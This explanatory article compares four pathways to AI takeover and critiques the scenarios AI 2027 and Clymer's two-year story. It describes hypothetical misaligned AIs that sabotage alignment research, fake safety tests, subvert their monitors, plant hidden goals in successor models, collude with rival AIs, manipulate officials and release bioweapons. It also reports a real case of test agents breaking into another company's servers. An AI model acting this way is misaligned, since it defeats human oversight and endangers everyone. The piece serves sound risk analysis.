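# Four ways a misaligned AI could take over the world: handed-over power, covert weapons, novel technology and political capture

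## What an AI takeover story is, and the four pathways

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems, against human interests, hold decisive power that people cannot take back. This has not happened. There are arguments that it could, and a smaller number of stories about how it might. These stories describe who builds the AI, what it does, which people help it or fail to notice, and when it becomes too late to stop it. They range from a long scenario with dated events to a passage in a TED talk, and they rely on a few terms that need defining first.

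### The basic terms

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developer (the company or state project that builds and runs it) did not intend. Many of the textbook examples are small. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) retells two of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head because its developers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys for themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. It picked up this different goal even though its reward was sound.

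Other researchers use "misaligned" more loosely. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three senses. In one, any failure to do competent work counts, so a chatbot that invents a citation is misaligned. In another, an AI is misaligned if its use worsens some harmful social trend. Takeover stories depend on the sense that Jha and colleagues call "takeover avoidance", in which a misaligned AI steers the real world towards undesirable results. The senses can conflict in practice, because reducing a model's factual errors makes it more reliable but would also make a misaligned model a more competent opponent.

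Misalignment comes in degrees, most of which threaten nobody. Thorstad's example is a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Misalignment also does not by itself mean that people have lost control, because good enough safety measures might still contain a misaligned system, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

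An AI that commanded a country's armies and power stations, and that no government could switch off, would have taken over. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got onto the internet and spent days inside the servers of another company, Hugging Face. That was a serious loss of control over some software, but it fell well short of a takeover because it gave the agents no lasting power over anyone. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale that grades loss of control by how much harm it does and how hard people would find it to interrupt. A takeover is at the extreme end of both measures.

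A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. In an August 2026 interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the breadth of the term with an AI that could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics and also improve the manufacturing process at the chip maker TSMC. Some takeover stories need a superintelligence, but others would work with a much less capable AI.

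A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough that nobody else can stop its holder. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the competition. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. The usual historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the United States could in theory have used those four years to make itself an unchallengeable world government. It did not, which shows that an actor with such an advantage may choose not to use it.

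### Why a misaligned AI might seek power, and who disputes it

A misaligned AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. The usual argument for this is called instrumental convergence, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Whatever an agent's final goal, it is more likely to reach that goal if it survives, keeps the goal intact and has more resources. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting its goal, since either would mean fewer paperclips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a longer argument around this idea, with six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful, goal-directed AIs; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still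 look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; (5) their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost power altogether; and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A takeover requires an AI that wants power so badly, and cares so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds no good argument for that stronger claim. The best-known formal attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves that if you shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world, at least as many shufflings favour keeping options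 open as closing them off. Shutdown closes off every option, so agents should tend to avoid it. Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. The same theorem then implies that agents will tend to go there and stay, so either the problem has an easy fix or counting shufflings is a poor way to predict what a real agent will do.

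That reply seriously weakens the theorem. His evidence from existing systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of how a far more capable agent would act. Controlled experiments are better evidence, though not yet decisive. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 of them for eight properties that an AI would need to escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself, and rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The experiments used artificial settings and models released up to mid-2025, which are well behind the AIs of late 2026.

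Experts still disagree widely about the risk. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) records that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about. The report drew on more than 100 contributors. Patel and Greenblatt debated at length whether the cheating behind the Hugging Face break-in would grow, in superintelligences, into a joint attempt to take over the world.

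### The four pathways

A misaligned AI that sought power on that scale would still need a way to get it. Alek Westover, in an undated draft, lists four "classic" ways and groups them like this because they "warrant somewhat different mitigations".

1. Handed-over power: people willingly give the AI control of armies, industry or research, and it later uses that control against them. Westover links this to *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025.
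2. Covert weapons: the AI secretly obtains weapons of known kinds. The story here is by Joshua Clymer, who posts as joshc.
3. Novel technology: the AI invents something against which no defence exists. Westover points to the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject.
4. Political capture: the AI governs through an office, a puppet or leaders who defer to it. Westover names no story for this one.

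The stories match the pathways only loosely. Westover calls *AI 2027* and the TED talk only "kind of similar" to the pathways he files them under, though Clymer's story heavily inspired his description of covert weapons. The pathways also overlap, since an AI with a friendly government might well receive an army from it. Sorting by how an AI takes power is useful because the method determines who can refuse, notice or resist. For example, a general can refuse to put an AI in command of drones, but that refusal does nothing to stop work in a secret laboratory.

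### Two other ways to sort the scenarios

A 2021 survey sorted seven takeover scenarios by different criteria: whether AI abilities jump suddenly or grow step by step, whether one AI takes over or many do, and what went wrong with the goals. It separated outer misalignment, where developers train the AI on the wrong objective (as in the tomato example), from inner misalignment, where the AI learns a goal other than the one in its training (as in the keys example). At one extreme is the "brain in a box", a single AI that becomes superintelligent very quickly in a world much like today's. At the other is the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which many AIs slowly take over more of society's work while pursuing targets such as reducing reported crime rather than actual crime, and humans gradually lose influence. That scenario has no identifiable point of no return,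 after which people could no longer stop the AI.

A companion piece describes a trade-off that applies to every story. A fast scenario needs an AI with extraordinary abilities, because the AI starts with almost nothing and wins before anyone can react. A slow scenario can work with weaker AIs, but it needs a reason for companies and governments to keep deploying them for years, in some versions despite a string of accidents. That reason is usually competitive pressure. Some readers may find this human behavior as hard to believe as the AI's powers in a fast scenario.

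Greenblatt listed several routes to takeover in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. The episode's title refers to four ways for AI to take over, but he names five: superhuman technology, superhuman strategy or manipulation, an "independent industrial base", "humans give the AIs everything they need", and a "sudden robot coup". He doubts that superhuman manipulation is possible, and thinks that "humans give the AIs everything they need" may be the most plausible of the five. The routes differ mainly in how capable the AI must be. Superhuman technology requires an AI far more capable than any human, whereas he thinks AIs nearer the human level might be able to build an independent industrial base or carry out a robot coup.

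Most of Greenblatt's labels fit into Westover's grouping. Superhuman technology falls under novel technology, the industrial base is closest to covert weapons, and both the robot coup and the gift of "everything they need" are forms of handed-over power. Manipulation has no separate category because an AI could use it on any of the four pathways. Greenblatt doesn't list political capture as a separate route.

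Compared with the 2021 survey, the fourfold grouping has larger gaps. It ignores speed and the cause of the misalignment, and it describes a single AI rather than several that compete or collude. It also handles gradual loss of control badly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the conventional "decisive" picture, a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one in which the danger builds up over time. Christiano's scenario is gradual and would have to go under handed-over power, even though nobody in it decides to hand power over and no AI turns against anyone.

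Any short list leaves out a lot, judging by the poll figures that accompany the 2021 survey. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among the possible causes. On average, they gave 16% to a superintelligence of the brain-in-a-box type, 18% to the first part of *What failure looks like*, 16% to its more violent second part, and 26% to war and misuse by people combined. The remaining quarter went to "other".

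### What a story can show

A story puts its steps in order, so a reader can point to the one that looks wrong. It can reveal an assumption that an abstract argument leaves hidden, such as that somebody has already built robots in large numbers, and it shows when people could still have acted. It is a poor guide to how likely the outcome is, especially when it is told well.

The reason is arithmetic, which a story with four steps can illustrate. We can give each step an invented probability, assuming the earlier steps have already happened.

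| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds an AI capable of attempting a takeover | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The AI is misaligned and tests fail to reveal it | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| It gains the means to take over by the route in the story | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Governments respond too late | 0.5 | 0.08 |

No step looks far-fetched, and the whole story has a probability of 8%. If the author adds that it all happens in 2031, and that detail has a probability of one in four, the story becomes more vivid but its probability falls to 2%. People tend to judge the more detailed story more likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt gives the example that people will rate it more likely that somebody is a librarian with some typical librarian's trait than that the person is a librarian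 at all.

Multiplying the steps of one story gives the probability of that story alone, here 8%, and not the overall risk of a takeover. An AI that fails to get its means by one route may try another, and the table leaves those attempts out. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster that needs several conditions together can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Carlsmith's six premises work this way. If any one of several conditions would be enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the likeliest of them. Sotala (2016) argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that AI risk is of this second kind, so blocking a single pathway does not make people safe. Sotala later extended the point in a book chapter to the ways an AI might become dangerously capable, gain autonomy or choose when to turn on people.

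In the invented example, the first two steps, a capable AI and undetected misalignment, are common to all four pathways and together have a probability of 0.4. The last two steps are specific to each pathway and together have a probability of 0.2. If this holds for all four pathways and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. Multiplying by the shared 0.4 gives a total risk of about 24%, three times the figure for the single story. Independence is a generous assumption, however. If the same weakness, such as a slow government, decided the outcome on every pathway, all four would succeed or fail together and the total would drop back to 8%.

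Closing one of the four routes completely would lower the 24% total only to about 20%. Halving the chance of undetected misalignment would lower it to 12%, because every route depends on that step. Thorstad's objection is strong for the same reason. If hardly any AI would ever want power at humanity's expense, the chance of undetected misalignment is close to zero, and the total can't exceed that chance however many routes there are.

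## AI 2027: people hand power to the AI

The best-known story of handed-over power is *AI 2027*, published online by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a rougher forecast of the next few years in 2021. Several of its predictions came true, including sweeping limits on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors on *AI 2027* were Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had worked on AI safety and policy; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the team's material as a story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

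The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the AIs in the story speed up AI research themselves, and the team considers everything after that much less certain. The first ending was a catastrophe, and they then wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same situation.

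### The race ending

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain is a few months ahead of its American rivals and concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research, so research is the first thing people hand over. By June 2027, most of its human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. By September, it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity.

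Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and reliably rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. Agent-4 therefore came to value succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward, and it treats OpenBrain's other rules as a nuisance. "AI 2027" compares it to a chief executive who wants profits and obeys regulations only as far as necessary. Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre, because if it keeps the company's trust, it will get to design its own successor.

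An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover even when its work gives it no reason to. The company's alignment researchers write a memo describing the evidence and asking the leadership to stop using Agent-4 until they understand what is going on. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The evidence is worrying but circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

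OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4's main job is now to build Agent-5, which is supposed to follow the company's written rules. Agent-4 secretly gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 instead. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. A model from the beginning of the year does most of the monitoring, but it is far too weak for the job.

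Agent-5 wins over the committee first and then Washington. By the end of 2027 powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult it directly, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, but it also plays down arguments against its own interests and arranges favours between politicians. *AI 2027* describes December 2027, two and a half years before the attack, as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

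In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, and promises better ones within a few months. The generals are uncomfortable about taking people out of the loop, but they agree. In Beijing the Chinese AIs make the same argument. Both countries create special economic zones, where an AI plans production and the government waives regulations. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere move there to build factories, following detailed instructions that Agent-5 gives them through their phones and glasses. By the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month.

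By 2029 both countries have huge new arsenals. As a way out, their AIs propose that each country replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which would want both nations to flourish. The governments accept and monitor the replacement. The deal is a sham, because the American and Chinese AIs had already agreed to support each other against humans, and Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. Life is very good for a while, with cures for most diseases, an end to poverty, and a generous basic income for people who no longer have real work. In 2030 the robot economy runs out of room and starts to expand around the places where people live. In the middle of that year, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and its drones kill the survivors.

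Westover classifies this story as handed-over power, but it includes two of the other pathways. Agent-5 governs through leaders who defer to it, which is political capture. By 2030 government and the media are so completely captured that Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build on land where people live. The final attack uses a known kind of weapon that the AI prepared in secret, as in the covert-weapons pathway. The takeover hardly depends on this attack, because by then Consensus-1 already commands the armies and most of the industry, and everybody in the story knows that people would lose a fight. Perfect protection against biological weapons would change how the story ends, but the AI would still be in charge.

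### The slowdown ending

The hopeful version branches off at the committee's decision. The United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers to help with alignment. OpenBrain gives up Agent-4's opaque form of reasoning and returns to models that think in written English, which researchers can read. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, they have to train many more misaligned models, spot the problem by reading the models' reasoning, and try again. OpenBrain loses its few months' lead over China by making the change, but it gains computing power from the merger.

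The resulting superintelligence is loyal to the Oversight Committee. According to the summary of AI 2027, the committee governs in a way that mostly benefits humanity and releases the AI to the public. China's superintelligence is still misaligned, but it is weaker, and the United States gives it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

Humans stay in control in this version, but only a very small number of them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander expects power to end up with a few dozen technology bosses and members of the executive branch, which he thinks one could fairly call "technofeudalism". *AI 2027* does not recommend either ending. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.

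### Why the AI waits, and how persuasive it has to be

At the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly seize power openly. It decides against a coup because people could probably still switch it off, and they have nuclear weapons and much more physical power than it does. A failed coup might stop it for good, whereas AI 2027 estimates that if it started colonising space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources within its reach. Agent-5 also needs machines to do the work that people do now. Alexander gives 2030 as the earliest date for an attack because by then the AI might have automated enough of the economy to survive without humans.

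This patience makes sense only if the AI does not expect anyone to expose or replace it. An AI that faced a serious audit next month, or a rival it could not bargain with, would have reason to act early despite the risk. Agent-5 can wait because it has subverted its monitors and struck a deal with its one serious rival.

The delay also makes good behaviour useless as evidence of alignment, because an aligned AI and a patient misaligned one would both spend 2028 and 2029 curing diseases and making people richer. In the story, people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery, and they ridicule those who predicted disaster.

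Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately avoided giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. They write that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible because at each handover the people in charge already want what Agent-5 recommends. The committee has decided that the models are probably safe, the White House wants to beat China, and the generals want better weapons. So experiments on how well AIs persuade people matter less to this story than one might expect.

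However, the claim holds only for persuasion. Agent-5 also falsifies the safety evidence that the committee relies on and sabotages the system that monitors it, which no ordinary lobbyist could do. Its political position depends entirely on the belief that it is safe. If the committee had even one alignment test that Agent-5 could not fake, good lobbying would probably not protect that position.

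### Could the robots multiply that fast?

The later part of the race ending depends on factories. At the end of 2028, the special economic zones are producing a million robots a month. AI 2027 says the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were fully self-sufficient, and that it doubles faster in practice because it can trade with human businesses.

Suppose first that robot output doubles every year. After *t* months the factories are producing 2^(*t*/12) million robots a month. Adding that up over the 18 months to mid-2030 gives:

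(12 / ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 32 million robots

The 32 million new robots amount to about one for every 260 people, or one for every five square kilometres of land. Yet by early 2030 in the story, the robot economy has filled all the zones and large parts of the ocean, and then covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It is hard to see how so few robots could have built so much.

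Faster doubling helps, but it has to be much faster. In AI 2027, growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, from a world economy that doubles every twenty years to one that doubles every 7.6 months (20 years divided by 10^1.5). The table applies the same calculation to this doubling time and some shorter ones.

| Doubling time of robot output | New robots by mid-2030 | Compared with the human population |
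|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32 million | 1 per 260 people |
| 7.6 months | 46 million | 1 per 180 people |
| 3 months | 270 million | 1 per 30 people |
| 2 months | 1.5 billion | 1 per 6 people |
| 1 month | 380 billion | 45 per person |

At AI 2027's own growth rate, there would be tens of millions of robots in 2030, but its picture of that year seems to require billions. With the total doubling every 7.6 months, it would not reach 1.5 billion until mid-2033. AI 2027 also suggests that a robot economy might eventually double in weeks, as some plant and insect populations do. To match the story, it would have to reach that speed during 2029.

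Counting robots is a crude test. The figures leave out everything built before the end of 2028, later robots would be better than earlier ones, and most of the zones' capacity goes into building more factories. Correcting for these could narrow the gap, but the corrections would have to be very large to close it.

The one-year doubling time is uncertain. AI 2027 supports it with a rough calculation about Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which produces about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tonnes. If a factory can produce its own weight in cars in under a year, a fully robotic economy might be able to reproduce itself as quickly. But a car factory assembles parts made in other factories from metal supplied by mines and mills elsewhere. The whole supply chain would have a much greater weight of equipment per tonne of cars, so its doubling time would be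 longer.

None of this rules out the takeover. Consensus-1 needs only enough machines to run its power stations, chip plants and robot factories without people, and it could have those before it covers the icecaps. Nobody knows how many robots that would take. If it took a billion, an AI with no rival could wait until the mid-2030s. Slower growth would give people more years to discover the deception, but in this story they would already have lost the means to act on it.

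### Would defences improve as well?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the end of the story in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with replies as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the story while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Even the pessimistic ending has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a civilisation capable of this could also protect itself against disease far better than ours can. He leaves aside whether superintelligence will come as soon as it does in the story or turn out misaligned.

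As an illustration, Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately so that they can isolate by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If software companies have AIs that are very good at finding flaws, they can fix the flaws before they release a program. People could also run an AI on their own devices that warns them when another AI is trying to manipulate them.

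Buterin argues that such defences could deter an AI that was already doing well, even if they did not guarantee survival and only made an attack likely to fail in part. He says this depends on Consensus-1 not controlling every local security force, not being able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and not dominating information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Kokotajlo expects real events to be messier than the attack in the story, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words. He concedes that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare and install defences against any particular attack, but replies that no such company exists by the time of the attack. The most capable AIs are all misaligned and working together. They develop the new defensive technology, and they can quietly neglect any project that would stop them. Even a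 country with an unhackable power grid would still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, doubted that the AIs could neglect defence without giving themselves away. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for its fifty most promising ideas, ask human experts for theirs, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo answered that a few employees might draw that conclusion but could not convince enough colleagues. Kokotajlo also thinks an aligned AI six months behind the leader would probably lose, whereas Davidson thinks six months matters little when the leader needs years to build its robots and factories.

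Kokotajlo's reply works if there is no capable, aligned AI outside the two leading projects in 2028, but AI 2027 never explains why there isn't one in its race ending. OpenBrain's American competitors start out three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo says he imagines that the leaders buy up, join with or crush their competitors during 2028, but he admits that the scenario does not spell this out. This is a big omission, because competition authorities, investors or the companies themselves might block such a consolidation. A surviving company could then build Buterin's defences, provided it had solved alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a company is unlikely to solve alignment in a race, because he expects the extra work to delay it by more than three months.

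Buterin and Kokotajlo both worry about the common belief that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI, make sure it is aligned and win the race with it. If that AI turns out to be misaligned, nobody else will be strong enough to resist it. Kokotajlo, though, would rather see governments regulate AI development together than rely on defence.

### Would institutions move that quickly?

The speed of events in AI 2027 depends on people as well as machines. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on the technology's capabilities. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, Agent-5's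 brilliance at AI research would be weak evidence that it could advise a president well, because that work is very open-ended.

Institutions do slow things down in parts of the scenario. In 2026 the Pentagon's procurement rules delay its use of AI, and in 2028 new drugs still move through the American regulator at what AI 2027 calls an "excruciatingly slow" pace. But during 2028 the delays disappear exactly where the plot depends on speed, as governments waive regulations in the economic zones and generals accept weapons that no person controls. AI 2027 attributes this to the arms race. It cites the Second World War as a precedent, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and assumes that superintelligent managers could do this about five times faster.

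The war shows that governments can reorganise an economy quickly when they fear defeat. It is weaker evidence that they would hand power to an AI in peacetime, less than a year after a newspaper reported that the company's own staff believed its AI was out of control. Some generals would surely remember that report. But by then American politicians in the story have been relying on Agent-5 for months, and they think China has something similar.

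Slower institutions would probably postpone the handover, and each extra year would give researchers another chance to detect the misalignment. That would be an improvement on the story, where the outcome depends on a decision made within weeks of the warning memo. But delay alone would not be enough, because a slow government may also take years to remove an AI it has adopted.

### How the authors' dates have moved

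The title AI 2027 refers to the single most likely year in its authors' forecasts, but their medians for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) ranged from 2028 to 2035. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AIs doing AI research produce ever better AIs, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They left the story unchanged, partly because revising it would have been annoying.

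Their forecasts moved later during 2025. In July they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI would outperform the best human programmers. In December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Newspapers reported the change, one under a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In January 2026 the group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors.

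A month later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events so far. On the predictions they could measure, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to roughly 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The forecasts then started to move earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures how long a coding task AI models can complete. Kokotajlo now thought that this length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much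 that he lowered the task length he thought full automation would require from three years of human work to one. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier still.

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In the scenario, it arrives in August 2027. As recently as this August, Kokotajlo, the most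 bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

Between July 2025 and November 2026, the group moved its dates back by several years and then forward again, almost to where they had started. The November forecast depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lifland and his colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible mistakes in their modelling, though they doubted that any would change the conclusion. But the forecast rests on better evidence than a trend in test scores, because that evidence concerns what AI is doing inside a developer.

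### The story and late 2026

The first handover in the story, of AI research to AIs, is already partly under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

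These figures are further from the scenario than they look. In the scenario, OpenBrain's research in June 2027 would slow by only half if all the humans left. An AI that writes most of the code while people decide what to build does useful work, but it is not yet running the laboratory. The gap might close quickly, as it does in the scenario, where OpenBrain goes from AI assistants to AI managers in about six months.

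Earlier in 2026, the actual speed-up from AI had looked far too small to fit the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts published the criticism that it was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by that point. The 65% in the scenario's grading came mostly from other measures, such as test scores and data centre construction. The reply was that developers' revenue had since risen above the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, which is some evidence of delegation across the economy, but it is weak evidence of how carefully they check its work.

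The November assessment changed some people's minds about takeover. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, whose best-known scenario is gradual, now thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Many others remained sceptical.

Real AIs have also behaved differently from the one in the scenario. Agent-4 stays in its data centre because it would lose the company's trust if it escaped, whereas OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The break-in was harmful, but it also gave everybody a warning that a patient misaligned AI would have avoided giving. AI 2027 does allow for escapes in a footnote, which lists reasons why an AI might try one.

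Armies are at an earlier stage. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for its work. In AI 2027, the Pentagon similarly expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Such contracts give officials and soldiers new tools but leave the decisions to them. No army has yet faced the key choice in the story. In 2028, commanders let the AI act without a person's approval, after months of excellent advice from a superintelligence and in the belief that their enemy has one too.

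## Clymer's two-year story: weapons developed in secret

U3, the AI in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, develops a biological weapon in secret and attacks early because it has rivals it cannot win over. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 can wait for years because its only serious rival has agreed to cooperate. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published his story in early 2025 and credits conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo and Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*. Both stories have an AI whose reasoning nobody can read and a close race between developers. Since the writers had talked to each other, the resemblance is weak evidence that either forecast is right.

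### The story in outline

The developer is OpenEye, a fictional American company. In February 2025 its newest model, U2, can operate a computer but is still a specialised tool. Its successor, U3, trains on huge numbers of programming and maths problems, and by October it writes almost all of OpenEye's code. A few months later it does research a hundred times faster than human experts.

U3 at first has the ethical manner that earlier models picked up from human writing. Training for high scores erodes it, and U3's goals drift into something OpenEye never intended. OpenEye's researchers have already caught U3 faking results. They train it to stop cheating, but they cannot tell whether they have changed its aims or only its behaviour, because it no longer reasons in words. They have little time to find out, since OpenEye's American competitors are four months behind and a Chinese one is seven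 months behind.

In early 2026 U3 secretly takes control of OpenEye's computers and begins rigging the company's safety experiments to give reassuring results. Copies of U3 reach Israel, China and Russia, and one gets onto the open internet, where it earns money and buys computing power. Some rival AIs are aligned and warn that OpenEye's tests do not work. One accuses U3 directly. Officials ignore the warnings because OpenEye's competitors would benefit if it slowed down.

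U3 then sets up companies with real directors, real employees and full legal standing. The staff believe they are looking for a medical cure, but they are helping to make a weapon. Meanwhile U3 convinces the United States and China that each is about to attack the other. They fight a short war that uses up most of their long-range conventional missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but security officials find the circumstances suspicious and the war does not escalate that far. Two weeks after it begins, U3 releases the weapon across the world. (Clymer's dates slip here, since the war starts in July 2026 and the release is in June.)

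When a fifth of humanity is dead, U3 offers governments help in exchange for surrender. Russia accepts, while the United States and China ignore the offer and fight. U3 outlasts them from hidden bases where human recruits do the work. By January 2027, only 3% of the world's population is alive. People rebuild industry under U3's direction, and by 2031 robots outnumber them. U3 could then kill the survivors, but it still has a trace of its original morality and keeps them in comfortable glass domes.

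### Why U3 hurries

By March 2026, U3's rivals are becoming more capable and more numerous. U3 sabotages the ones it can reach, but others are too well defended. It also cannot wait for presidents to put it in charge of armies or for chief executives to build the economy around it, because people decide too slowly. Clymer writes that the path U3 chooses is more violent than U3 would have liked. With more time, it might well have preferred handed-over power.

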